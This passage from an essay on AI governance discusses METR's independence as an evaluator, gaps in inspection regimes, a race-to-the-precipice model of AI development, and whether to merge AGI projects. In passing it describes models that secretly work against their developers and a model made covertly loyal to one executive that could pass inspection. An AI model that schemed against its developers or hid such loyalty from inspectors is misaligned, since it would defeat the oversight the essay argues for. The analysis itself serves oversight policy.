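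Anthropic could still withhold the evidence, and it refused when a British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on the pace of research. White (2026), who heads the company's business in Britain and Ireland, repeated its earlier reason for the redactions but accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR's independence is therefore very important, because the committee must rely on its judgement.

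METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also unpaid. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

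METR's ties to AI companies are social as well as financial. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of the companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. This last objection is the hardest to answer because, although Anthropic compares its inspectors to bank examiners, a bank cannot send its examiners away, and the regulator behind them can order the bank to change what it does.

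The OpenAI assignments also do not cover misuse of a company's models by its own leaders. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model that a chief executive had made loyal to one person would be doing what a developer intended, so it might pass. To find such loyalty, inspectors would need records of who ordered each change to the training, freedom to interview staff, and the right to publish their findings without the company's approval.

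Legislation could give inspectors powers that companies cannot take back. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support inspectors, including their funding, access and independence. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given some legal protection to developers who obtained a certificate. But if developers can choose their certifier, they have a reason to pick a lenient one.

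### One project or several

The pledge and the fund spread money, and inspectors spread information, so none of them gives criminals access to a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights carries that risk, and rivals who gain the technology may also race harder. Some people conclude that AGI should be built by one joint project, run by one or more governments, rather than by competing companies.

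Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the danger of a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, and more care slows it down. The fastest team wins. If the winner's level of care is *s*, its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds losing.

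Suppose everyone knows that one team leads by *Δ*. The second team can overtake it only by being less careful by at least that amount, which gives the second team a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as

*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

so this is the most care the leader can take without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's care is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 83%. More teams usually mean smaller leads. If the teams' abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

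The model supports sharing the gains as well as having fewer projects. If enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the lead stays at 0.3, the leader can take full care and the risk disappears. A pledge to share profits would reduce enmity, though a company that gave away 12% would still much prefer to win. Governments also race because they fear what a rival would do with the technology, and sharing profits would not remove that fear.

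The risk of theft is another argument for fewer projects. If each project had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 40% with ten. A joint project would be a more valuable target, but a government could probably protect it better than a company could, so the real difference is hard to predict.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these considerations in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and leaned against merging the projects. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips might give the West a longer lead and more time for safety, or it might push China to speed up. Hadshar and Davidson were also unsure whether a merger would improve security, but they were more confident that it would concentrate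 power, since a single project would have no Western competitor and would probably have close ties to a government.

That last point matters most, given how much a coup depends on exclusive access. Comparing a merger with open weights also makes the case for merging look stronger than it is. Three or four companies that guard their weights avoid most of the misuse that would follow if everyone had them, and they could agree to slow down together if inspectors at each company could confirm to the others that it was complying. With several projects, an employee who objects to an order can take a job elsewhere, and METR can compare its findings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A single government project would need inspectors even more, but the government could choose them itself.
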